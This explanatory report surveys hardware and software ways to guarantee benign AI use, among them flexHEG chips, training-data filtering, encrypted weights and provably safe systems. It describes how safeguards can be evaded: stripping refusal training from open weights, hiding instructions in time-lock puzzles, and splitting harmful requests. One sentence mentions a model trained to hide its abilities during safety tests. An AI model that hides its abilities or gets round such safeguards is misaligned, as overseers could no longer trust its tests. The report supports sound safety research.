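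| A sends its result to B | A: 20 | A: 20, B: 0 |
| B performs 10 operations | A: 20 | A: 20, B: 10 |
| A performs 5 more | A: 25 | A: 20, B: 10 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 25, B: 10 | A: 20, B: 10 |

Chip A's list now correctly adds up to 35. If the chips had kept running totals instead, A would have added B's 30 to its own 25 and reached 55, counting A's first 20 operations twice. B's list still correctly gives 20 for A, because A's last five operations did not affect any data at B.

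Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so a list for a million chips would take about 28 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this small compared with the gigabytes that chips typically exchange. The list's size would matter more for short messages, but chips could shorten the list by combining the counts for a group.

The interlock also needs a trustworthy count from its own chip. It could use the chip's counters, examine the code or estimate the count from power use, although the experiments in the previous section suggest that power use gives only a rough estimate.

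A developer could also cheat by stopping just below the limit, saving the half-trained model, and bringing it back as "training data" for a supposedly new run. The interlock would therefore record a hash of all data from outside, and an auditor would have to confirm what the data was. Alternatively, the system could accept only data that had existed for several months. With a limit of 10^26 operations and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 would take ten runs with nine delays between them, or at least 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne count ten delays and get 30.)

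### Which rules about benign use it could enforce

A flexHEG device could enforce any rule that software can check using the chip's data and signed statements. For example, it could refuse to run a powerful model that had not passed a safety test. It could also release a model's weights only in encrypted form, readable only by other flexHEG devices that keep the model's safety filters switched on, so the same restrictions would apply to each new owner. This last rule is probably the most useful one about harm that the design could enforce, but the filters would still have to recognise harmful requests.

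Like any other chip, the device could not determine a user's intent or who ultimately benefits from a job. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for weaknesses in a computer system, which looks the same whether the user wants to repair or exploit them.

Even a rule about safety tests is hard to make reliable, because a developer could train a model to hide its abilities during the test. No one has yet found a way to prove, without exposing the developer's secrets, that no such training took place. A developer could also divide a large system into several models that each stay below the limit, although Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse.

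In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider a stricter version in which devices would block all large jobs except approved types. They imagine governments adopting it after a serious AI accident and gradually approving more uses. This version would come closest to allowing only beneficial work, but its major drawback is that useful jobs would have to wait for approval. People could also still misuse an approved model's answers, and the model's dangers might become clear only after years of use.

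### Who may change the rules

Under Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, a small group of major states or blocs would act as "approvers", and every approver would have to sign any rule change. Smaller states could share one approver's position. Updates would expire after a fixed period, such as three months, so that owners could not keep using old rules forever.

As with a licence that needs every signature, one refusal could then stop every device. The scheme therefore lets a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, extend the current rules. This creates another way to cheat. Even if all the approvers agree on stricter rules, a few could secretly sign an extension of the old ones for their own data centres. Devices there could not detect that newer rules existed. Chips could report which version they were running, but a state might claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit.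 Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's signing key in a device that numbers its signatures and cannot sign two conflicting versions, but they leave the details to future research.

The devices could also fall back on a permanent basic set of rules, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights. These rules might always allow small groups of chips to run anything. But nobody could fix a loophole in permanent rules, and Aarne and Petrie think they would be very hard to build into early versions.

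### Why enforcement could make a treaty less stable

Automatic enforcement might seem safer than a promise backed by verification, but Aarne and Petrie think a verification-only treaty would probably be more stable. They use a simple model with two rival states. Keeping the treaty is worth 1 to each state, winning an AI race is worth *W*, and losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If *c* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *q* is the chance that the first state to break the treaty wins if there is no catastrophe, cheating pays only when

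*W* × (1 − *c*) × *q* > 1.

With *W* = 1.5 and *c* = 0.1, *q* must exceed 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9) ≈ 74%. A verification-only treaty lets the other state respond as soon as it discovers the cheating, so the cheater's advantage should be small. Under automatic enforcement, however, a state that secretly learned to unlock its own chips would be racing a rival whose chips were still restricted.

The model depends heavily on guesses. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%. The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than a global catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie admit this is unrealistic, and it may understate the temptation to cheat. But the warning about enforcement depends on how long the other side would need to catch up, not on these exact values.

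### Whether the case could resist a state

The most immediate objection is that a state could break the case. Petrie and Aarne believe that states can probably defeat even the best existing cases, though they cannot say what this would cost per device. When they wrote, only four products, from IBM and a company called Private Machines, had the highest US certification for such cases. Nobody had publicly broken these four, but researchers had broken an older IBM product.

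Petrie and Aarne reply that the protection only has to make cheating not worthwhile. A state that wanted to train a huge model secretly might have to open thousands of cases undetected, despite random inspections, foreign intelligence agencies and possible whistleblowers. This answer is good for large training runs but weak for theft, since opening a single device might be enough to steal a valuable model. A software flaw could be worse, because it might unlock every device at once. Mathematical proofs about the firmware could reduce that risk, but there is no equivalent proof for the case.

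Their historical example is less convincing. They say the Biological Weapons Convention made cheating harder through inspections at short notice. But the treaty has no regular inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after signing it.

### Who builds the guarantee processor

Everyone also has to trust the processor that does the checking. A country that helped to design it could deliberately leave in a subtle weakness, and a factory could add a circuit that is not in the published design. Aarne and Petrie mention the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency weakened the cryptographic standard Dual_EC_DRBG. A public design helps, but experts might still miss a deliberate flaw, especially in the physical case, because physical security is a less rigorous field than cryptography.

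They propose that countries design the device together and justify each choice to one another. Representatives of each bloc would then watch production, and inspectors would take apart about one finished device in every thousand and compare it with the design. If a factory produced 1,000 compromised devices, the chance of picking at least one would be

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%.

With 100 compromised devices, the chance that the sample includes one drops to about 10%, and with ten it is 1%. Sampling is therefore much better at stopping mass sabotage than at stopping a spy who needs only a few altered devices. Assigning devices to customers at random would help, because the saboteur could not choose who received the altered ones. Inspectors would also have to recognise the hidden change in any device they sampled.

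Rival blocs could instead each make their own guarantee processor and put both in the same device. The two processors' outputs would always have to match, so a back door in one would not be enough to cheat. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the extra cost might rise from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. But either bloc could stop the chip by making its processor give a different output. Three processors with a majority vote would solve that problem if the countries could find a third maker they all trusted. The countries would also need a case that everyone trusted, or several nested cases. The network taps in the previous section do not need a jointly trusted processor, but they record only what crosses the data centre's boundary.

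### What exists and what is missing

The 2024 memo predicted "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025 if there was a coordinated research effort. The interim report by Petrie and colleagues mentions a proof of concept then being built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, with most of the money going to the AI processor. Its builders did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. By April 2025 there was a prototype that took detailed power measurements. A year later, Ansari's survey still listed claims from a separate guarantee processor among ideas with no working prototype, so Ansari evidently did not think this early work demonstrated the full concept.

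The 2025 overview expresses confidence that "some variant" is technically feasible, but expects early versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. Petrie and Aarne propose a development programme costing $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for its four main projects add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, not counting the effort to combine the results. They are least certain about how easily the device would fit into current data centres. Engineers still have to find out how often a sealed chip would need repair, and whether the guarantee processor can check a large training job without interfering with it.

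Even if the flexHEG proposal succeeded, it would not automatically cover chips already in use. Governments could register these chips, inspect the buildings that house them and fit some with guarantee processors. Aarne and Petrie think a register could be fairly complete, because a small number of companies own most of the relevant chips, but they accept that it would be hard to prove that a government has no secret data centre. They would probably exempt consumer graphics cards, because they think training very powerful models across thousands of homes is unlikely to be practical. That exemption makes sense for controlling the most advanced models, but it would not prevent harmful uses that need only a home computer.

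### How governments could abuse it

A device that enforces safety rules could just as easily enforce political ones. A government that controlled the updates could block work on a banned language or favour chips owned by its allies. The interim report acknowledges that the technology could make mass surveillance and control more efficient.

The flexHEG proposal includes two protections. It would limit enforcement to specialised AI chips and leave personal communication devices alone. Rule changes would need the consent of several major states, which should prevent any one of them from using the system against the others. The proposal also argues that governments will try to control AI anyway if they come to see it as comparable to nuclear technology, probably by more intrusive means.

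Requiring consent from several states is a reasonable defence against one state's ambitions, but it does little to protect people whose interests all those states are willing to ignore. Governments that disagree on most issues might still agree to restrict tools that help dissidents. Exempting personal devices is also only a partial safeguard, because phones often send AI requests to data centres.

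Aarne and Petrie argue that verification without enforcement would give states no new power to coerce, because users would know what they were proving and could refuse an illegal demand. This is a meaningful protection in a country with independent courts, but elsewhere a government could write the demand into law and order a company to prove that its model had been trained to follow official doctrine. Companies can sometimes evade such orders today by exaggerating how well they comply, and a reliable guarantee processor would make this evasion harder.

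## Models that refuse harmful requests on the user's own hardware

A flexHEG device could require a model's safety filters to stay on, but nobody sells one. People who run AI on their own computers mostly use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Requests for help with a poison or a break-in may be refused by the model itself or by a program running beside it. Because these safeguards act on the content of a request, they come closer to guaranteeing benign use than a location check or an operation counter does. But they are stored as files on the owner's disk, so the owner can change or remove them.

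### Three methods, and what the owner can undo

After training a model on a huge collection of text, a developer can train it further on sample requests paired with good replies. This adjusts the weights until the model usually refuses harmful requests, but the model still contains the knowledge needed to answer them.

In data filtering, the developer removes dangerous material from the training text before training the model, so the model cannot give a good answer to a harmful request even if it doesn't refuse.

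Screening leaves the main model unchanged. A second, usually smaller model checks each incoming request or outgoing answer and blocks those it classifies as harmful.

On a company's servers, these methods reinforce one another because customers can only send requests and read replies. Someone who runs the model on their own hardware can leave out the screen, which is a separate program. They can also change the weights to remove the refusal training, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites evidence that such safeguards can be removed quickly and cheaply. The developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Filtering the training data is harder to undo, because the owner has to restore the missing knowledge rather than just disable a safeguard.

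### Models that never learned the dangerous part

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how hard that is. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove biology that might help someone make a weapon. To measure the models' knowledge of this biology safely, they used a public quiz on related but fairly harmless topics.

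The filter had two stages. The first checked each training document against a list of suspicious terms, which another language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could examine the rest. It used less than 1% of the computing that went into training the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

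Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the quiz, which was multiple choice with four options, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop.

To simulate a hostile owner, the researchers then retrained the models on the missing biology. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this retraining, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training. Retraining on unrelated encyclopaedia text did not restore the knowledge, which matters because lawful owners often adapt models to their own work.

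O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone who can run a hundred can probably run more. They expect the shortage of good text to be the bigger obstacle. The quiz and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material would be harder to collect. Obtaining it would be a real barrier for an amateur, though a state could do it with little difficulty.

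Filtering also does not stop a model from using information supplied with the question. The filtered models did well on an "open-book" test in which each question came with a passage containing the answer. A filtered model connected to a search engine could therefore look up what it never learned, although its owner could do the same search without it. A further safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics made the open-book test much harder for the models, but no combination of defences withstood every attack the researchers tried.

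Filtering seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Other teams have filtered out toxic text and found that this sometimes made their models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with anything from almost any text. Much everyday harm, such as harassment or romance scams, requires no rare knowledge. Filtering also withholds the same facts from vaccine researchers as from terrorists. A company that hosts a model could give trusted users a separate database of sensitive material, but a downloaded model cannot verify who is trusted.

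More precise filters would reduce that drawback. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents, which keeps more of the useful text for the same reduction in dangerous ability. The effect was larger in larger models. But the experiments did not go far beyond 7 billion parameters, and a much more capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter missed.

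### Moonshot's filtered model

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model roughly 400 times larger, to limit its usefulness for hacking before publishing the weights. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed hacking material from two later phases of training and kept general coding material. One of those phases was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

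Moonshot then compared the model with a similar version trained without these measures. On its test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the unfiltered version scored 90.5% and the filtered one 81%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The filtered model failed twice as often but still succeeded about four times out of five. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, puts the previous model's score at 33%. The unfiltered version therefore gained 57.5 points over the previous model, and filtering removed 9.5 of them, or about a sixth.

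This effect is much weaker than in the biology experiments, probably for two reasons. First, *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the new model as built on the same base as its predecessor, so the filtering apparently did not reach the original training data. Second, hacking is hard to separate from programming. Someone who can find a bug in order to fix it has most of the skill needed to exploit it, and Moonshot wanted to keep the model good at code. The comparison also covers only the model as Moonshot trained it, and does not show how much of the difference would remain if an owner retrained it.

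Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and stronger closed models already existed. That is a sensible limit for a company that can't withdraw a release, but a closed model with the same skills is less dangerous because its developer can monitor how people use it. British and American government testers had examined the earlier Kimi K3 in July (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, while the leading US models reached 28.5, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The public versions of those US models keep their safeguards switched on. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did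 not block requests for offensive hacking, and quotes the British testers' warning of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open models.

### Weights that run only with their safeguards

Hardware could in principle prevent the owner from removing a model's refusal training and safety filters. The developer would publish the weights only in encrypted form and send the decryption key only to a device whose attestation report showed that it was running the approved filter. The model would then run inside a trusted execution environment, where the owner could neither retrain it nor bypass the filter.

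Researchers have designed several parts of such a system. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) describes a small device whose ordinary software receives an encrypted model and passes it to a protected part of the processor, which checks the signature, decrypts the model and runs it. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a way to run safety tests inside protected hardware, so a developer could also ask for proof that these exact weights had passed. In *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a design for confidential safety audits, one party releases data only if every measurement matches. The paper also warns that an administrator who can log in through the approved software could change the code after the device has signed its report.

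The flexHEG reports suggest passing on weights under such conditions. Gomes nearly proposes the same for open-weight models. Gomes mainly argues that blocking downloads pushes people towards smuggled chips, foreign services and unsupervised use. It would also hurt poorer countries, many of which cannot train their own models. Researchers found public cloud regions with GPUs in only 30 countries. Gomes would therefore let weights circulate widely and have the hardware verify the conditions under which they run.

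Gomes suggests three initial rules: chips would keep signed records of large training runs, chips would check in regularly with an authority, and the most capable models would run only as attested copies, to prevent unauthorised duplication. None requires a safety screen, and Gomes stresses that the rules do not restrict how people deploy models. Adding a screen to the list of attested software would be a small technical step, but the record-keeping system would then control content.

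Either version would have to deal with hardware already in use. Gomes compares the transition to the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-destroying chemicals over many years while old equipment wore out. That is encouraging for chips, but model files don't wear out. More than two million models were public on the website Hugging Face by 2025, and people can go on running them without any check.

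Leaks are a bigger problem, because an owner who extracts the decrypted weights from one device can share them with everybody. The physical attacks on current Intel and AMD processors make this realistic, particularly when the attacker has the device at home.

Most protected environments run on CPUs, and Gomes cites tests in which ordinary GPUs ran a model 12 times as fast. Nvidia's confidential mode has largely solved the speed problem on data-centre chips, but someone with a laptop would still face the slower option. Isolated machines would need periodic renewals, with the same risks as any expiring licence. The scheme would also need a few chipmakers to cooperate, and Gomes accepts that governments could abuse it.

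Such a model would also probably no longer be open in a useful sense. Researchers could not examine its weights, and a health ministry could not freely adapt it to a local language. The developer could allow retraining inside the protected area, but somebody would then have to retest every adapted model. Gomes worries that strict rules and false positives would drive users to ungoverned alternatives, and an unencrypted model from a competitor would be easy to find.

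### What no fast screen can recognise

Even if no owner could remove the screen, it would still have to detect harm. Companies such as Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia offer screening software, but *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no fast screen can work.

Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The creator multiplies two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, to get *n*. The solver receives *n* and a starting number *r*, and has to calculate

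*r*^(2^*t*) modulo *n*,

which means squaring *r* a total of *t* times and keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n*. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra processors do not help. The creator can take a shortcut by first reducing 2^*t* modulo (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

If *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, then *n* = 77. The solver starts with 2 and squares ten times modulo 77, getting 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The creator works out that 2^10 = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 6 × 10 = 60, so the answer is 2^4 = 16. With very large primes and a large *t*, the solver does vastly more work than the creator.

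In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful instruction, using the solution to a puzzle as the key, and hides the result in the wording of an innocent-looking request. A powerful model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. If the filter checking requests runs much faster than the model, no test it has time to run can distinguish this request from a harmless one.

The theorem depends on several conditions. Time-lock puzzles must exist, as many cryptographers believe they do. The screen must be much faster than the model and have no access to its internal workings. Harmless requests must be varied enough to hide a message in. Most importantly, the model must look for such puzzles and obey what it finds in them, and Ball and colleagues had to build one specially. They acknowledge that this model is contrived, but point out that a weakness in Ethereum contracts that was thought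 to be only theoretical led to the theft of more than $60 million in 2016. Their warning matters most to someone who downloads a model from a developer they have no reason to trust.

A related theorem shows that a screen that reads the model's answers can fail even if it runs for longer than the model, provided that the harm depends on something no efficient program can work out from the text. Ball and colleagues again construct both the model and the standard of harm, but they also give the more ordinary example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of customer. The harm may become clear only when a company carries out the plan.

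Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters cannot make AI safe and that judgment has to be part of the model. This goes further than the theorems, which show only that screening fails for some models. A fast screen might still work well on a particular real model. The main theorem also does not rule out a screen that reads the model's internal calculations or one that is as powerful as the model itself, though a screen that powerful could double the computation required. Even if judgment is built into the model, an owner can retrain the model to remove it unless the hardware prevents that.

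### Harm from harmless parts

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, describe a weakness that does not need a specially built model. A user can divide a harmful project into parts that are each harmless, ask for them in separate conversations and put them together afterwards. They write the harmful result as

*w* = *S*(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ),

where each *e* is an acceptable answer and *S* is the plan for combining them. The screen can examine every *e* but never *S*, which stays in the user's head. Glukhov and colleagues compare this with a loophole in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, in which several robots each carry out a step that seems innocent and together poison someone.

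The user has to know *S* already or be able to learn it. In the extreme case, a model that supplies single letters provides the parts of every dangerous document, but it helps nobody who doesn't already know the text. The method is therefore more useful to a knowledgeable person who wants to save time than to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask for. Glukhov and colleagues say the practical risk has to be judged case by case.

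They also prove that a screen that must catch a forbidden answer in every possible disguise has to block everything or nothing. The proof assumes that the model can apply any disguise the user describes and that the screen sees only the answer.

None of this rules out partial protection. Glukhov and colleagues did not study screening methods that read a model's internal workings. They recommend treating misuse as a security problem, by limiting who may use which tools and monitoring users over time. A company can do this because its customers have accounts. On a private computer, the equivalent would be a permanent record of everything the owner asks, and the owner could still get each part of a harmful answer from a different model.

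### Ten harmful requests in a million

These proofs concern the worst cases, but screening is also difficult in ordinary ones when harmful requests are rare. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10 of every million requests are harmful, and that a screen catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. For every million requests, it would catch about 10 harmful ones and block about 10,000 harmless ones. Few screens for requests this varied would be much more accurate.

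| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Harmless requests | 9,999.9 | 989,990.1 | 999,990 |

About 10 true alarms sit among 10,000 false ones. The chance that a blocked request was really harmful is

9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 9,999.9) ≈ 0.1%.

Catching every harmful request would add only a tenth of a true alarm. The screen could wrongly block only about one harmless request in 100,000 if half its alarms were to be real. The share of real alarms also depends on how common harmful requests are. If one request in a hundred were harmful, the original screen would produce 9,900 true alarms and 9,900 false ones.

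A second check would help, as it did in O'Brien and colleagues' data filter. If another screen with the same error rates rechecked every blocked request, and made mistakes independently of the first, about 100 harmless requests would still be blocked, along with 9.8 harmful ones. In practice the two screens would make some of the same mistakes. For example, both would be likely to misclassify a crime novelist's question about poisons.

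Whether 10,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on what the device does after one. If the model only declines to answer, 1% of harmless requests fail. Most people will rephrase, but some will look for a way to remove the filter, as owners of a 3D printer that rejected their wall hangers might. If the device locked itself or called the police, about a thousand innocent requests would trigger that response for every harmful one. A company can have staff review the alarms first, but a private device can't get that review unless it sends the owner's request to someone else.

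The 99% detection rate is also less impressive against someone who keeps trying. If each new wording had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeded would be

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

A company can suspend an account after a few blocked requests. A device could do the same only if it kept a count that its owner could not reset.

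## Devices that run only what has been proved safe

A screen that catches 99% of harmful requests still lets some through. But if a mathematical proof establishes that a program never does a certain thing, no input can make the program do it, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose "provably compliant hardware", which relies on such proofs. A graphics processor, for example, would run a program only if it came with a proof that it obeys a stated rule.

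One of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. The chip that runs the AI, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the plot could fail at any stage. They compare this to drug approval, except that the hardware would enforce the standard automatically.

They also argue that this is the only way to control an AI more capable than people. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, some sequence of events must violate it, and a clever enough attacker may find that sequence. The logic is sound, but a proof that exists may be far too long for anyone to find. The argument also applies only to the mathematical model of the machine, and real machines can behave in ways the model leaves out.

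### Finding a proof and checking one

The underlying technique, proof-carrying code, dates from the 1990s. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* describes it as a way for a computer to check quickly and easily that someone else's program is safe to run. Whoever sets the rule, for example "this program never writes outside its own memory", writes it in a formal language. The programmer supplies the program with a proof that it obeys the rule. The device works out what must be true for the program to obey the rule, then checks that each line of the proof follows from the axioms or from earlier lines. If any line fails, the program does not run.

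Secure boot, by contrast, checks only who signed a program. A graphics card that required proof that a driver would keep its mining limiter on would have rejected the one Nvidia released by mistake.

Finding a proof means searching through an enormous number of possibilities. If each symbol in a proof had only two options, there would be 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, candidate proofs 40 symbols long. Splitting the problem into two independent halves of 20 symbols would reduce that to 2 × 2^20, or about 2.1 million. Checking a finished proof only requires reading it through once. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line checker that can handle proofs in nearly all of mathematics. They would let an AI write the program and the proof but never the checker, so people would need to understand only the checker and the rule.

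A recent proof in pure mathematics shows how well this works. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with help from the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long and uses Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community verified it in about a day. Two of the checkers they used have been proved unable to accept an incorrect proof.

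A device could keep a list of the programs it had already checked, so the check need not slow down later runs. The guarantee processor in the flexHEG proposal would be a natural place to run the checker.

### A drone that stays inside its boundary

Suppose the rule is that a drone's controller must never command a flight across a boundary. Let *d* be the distance to the boundary in metres, *v* the drone's speed towards it, and *b* how strongly the drone can brake. The drone needs *v*² ÷ (2*b*) metres to stop, so the controller has to keep this condition true:

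*d* ≥ *v*² ÷ (2*b*).

Ten times a second, the controller receives a command and calculates where that command would take the drone over the next tenth of a second. It passes the command on only if the drone would stay inside the boundary throughout and could still stop in time afterwards; otherwise, it brakes the drone.

The proof goes step by step. At take-off the drone is stationary and inside the boundary, so the condition holds. If the condition holds at one check and the controller accepts the command, it will hold at the next check too, because the controller has just tested that. If the controller brakes for a time *t*, the drone travels *vt* − *bt*²/2, and its new stopping distance is

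(*v* − *bt*)² ÷ (2*b*) = *v*² ÷ (2*b*) − (*vt* − *bt*²/2).

The stopping distance shrinks by the distance travelled, so the condition still holds. It therefore holds at every later check, however long the flight lasts.

With *v* = 10 metres per second and *b* = 5 metres per second squared, the drone needs 10 metres to stop. When the drone is 11 metres from the boundary, the controller accepts a command to hold its speed, because the drone will still have 10 metres left at the next check. At 10 metres, the controller refuses the same command and brakes, and the drone stops at the boundary.

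The commands can come from anyone, including a neural network that nobody understands. This is useful because language models, according to Tegmark and Omohundro, are too messy to verify directly. They would prefer to have AI convert what a neural network has learned into ordinary programs with proofs, but today's leading models are still neural networks. A small verified controller can restrict such a model without anyone having to prove how it works.

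### What the drone proof assumes

The proof covers the controller's commands, but the drone's flight also depends on its sensors, its motors and the wind. If a gust from behind reduces effective braking from 5 to 4, the drone needs 10² ÷ 8 = 12.5 metres to stop. If the controller starts braking 10 metres from the boundary, the drone overshoots it by 2.5 metres, even though the proof is still correct.

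An engineer can allow for this. If the drone can always brake at 4 or more and its measured position is never wrong by more than 3 metres, the controller can start braking when the sensor shows 12.5 + 3 = 15.5 metres. A new proof would then cover every gust and sensor error within those limits. But the engineer has to choose the limits, and an attacker can exceed them, for example by faking GPS signals.

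*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a general version of this approach. Dalrymple also developed the flexHEG concept. A world model describes how the system and its surroundings behave, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier guarantees that the system meets the specification within that model. For the drone, the world model consists of the equations of motion and the limits on braking and sensor error, and the specification is the boundary.

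The guarantee can also be an upper limit on a probability. If the chance that a drone leaves its area is at most one in a million per flight, a million flights should produce no more than about one escape on average. The world model does not have to be complete. It can assume worse conditions than the drone is likely to meet, as the braking limit does. This makes the guarantee more reliable, but it also rules out some manoeuvres that would have been safe.

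### From 20 person-years to 123 libraries

The best-known verified program is seL4, the core of an operating system. It has 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) says that verifying it took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, so each person verified roughly 435 lines of code a year.

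The US defence research agency DARPA tested such software on real vehicles in its HACMS project. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on systems that included a manned helicopter. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple concludes from HACMS that software defenders can win outright against attackers who have no physical access. The results are strong evidence that verification improves security in practice, but the high cost of verification kept it rare.

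In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in verification, showed that AI can do much of this work. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). This is 900 times as many lines as the seL4 proof, though a line written by a machine may not represent as much work as one written by a person.

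Testing cannot cover every input, since even a 16-byte file has 256^16, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible versions. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* explains that Claude turned the existing tests into formal statements about all inputs and wrote proofs, which a separate program called Rocq checked. Claude also fixed bugs it found and proved the corrected versions. Testers had missed one bug in an image decoder because it appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory.

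The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where the tests call a library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes a guarantee that, for any input under 64 MB, the program will exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. The proofs apply to the compiled program, so a faulty compiler cannot undermine them. However, they cover only programs for RISC-V processors that run one task at a time and contain all the code they need, and they assume a mathematical model of the Linux operating system. Most phones and servers use other types of processor. The proofs also leave out any part of a library that the tests do not reach.

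A program can exit normally and still give the wrong answer. An image decoder that turned every photo black could pass if it never crashed. But hackers commonly use memory errors to take over computers, so ruling these errors out would make any AI device safer from outsiders.

A device that ran only proved programs would still reject nearly everything people run today. Dalrymple notes that running Nvidia chips under seL4 would require adding Nvidia's drivers and verifying them, which would take a lot of work even if AI did some of it. The device could start by requiring proofs for only a few programs, such as those that control its network connection, and isolate the unproved programs from them.

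### Gaps between the proof and the machine

A proof is about a mathematical description of a program, which may differ from the program that runs. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, produces cryptographic evidence that a particular model wrote a particular reply. Its developers proved in Lean that the protocol is sound, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that they do not promise that their paper, the Lean version and the running code match. FlashProve also needs about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and it would certify harmful replies as well as helpful ones.

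Verified software can also contain bugs that its proofs do not cover. In February 2026 Symbolic Software (2026) published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company known for formal verification.

The checker also needs a sound root of trust. In December 2026 Anthropic researchers reported a flaw in Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for chips. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) explains that a fault in its update process could let a chip run unverified firmware. An attacker might be able to use such a flaw to replace the proof checker with a program that accepts everything.

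An owner with physical access could attack the circuits instead. Dalrymple is more confident that engineers can secure software than that they can secure hardware against such attacks. Tegmark and Omohundro want a proof that a device will detect every physically possible attack, but they list this as a problem for future research. Until someone solves it, the term "provably compliant hardware" is partly a misnomer, because the proofs cover the software and the rest of the device depends on ordinary engineering.

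### ARIA's change of plan

The British funder ARIA has made the most direct attempt to develop these ideas, through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple launched it, and Nora Ammann now directs it. In 2024, ARIA originally planned to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build support for letting powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper" that verified its decisions.

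ARIA dropped much of that plan. In November 2025 it cancelled a project to develop specialised AI for the work. Dalrymple told ARIA (2025) that many of the necessary abilities would probably emerge without the project, and the proofs that Claude wrote a year later support that judgment. Ammann says that £18 million went to software tools instead. ARIA then cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems because, according to its *Safeguarded AI*, progress had disproved the assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can run an equally powerful model without one.

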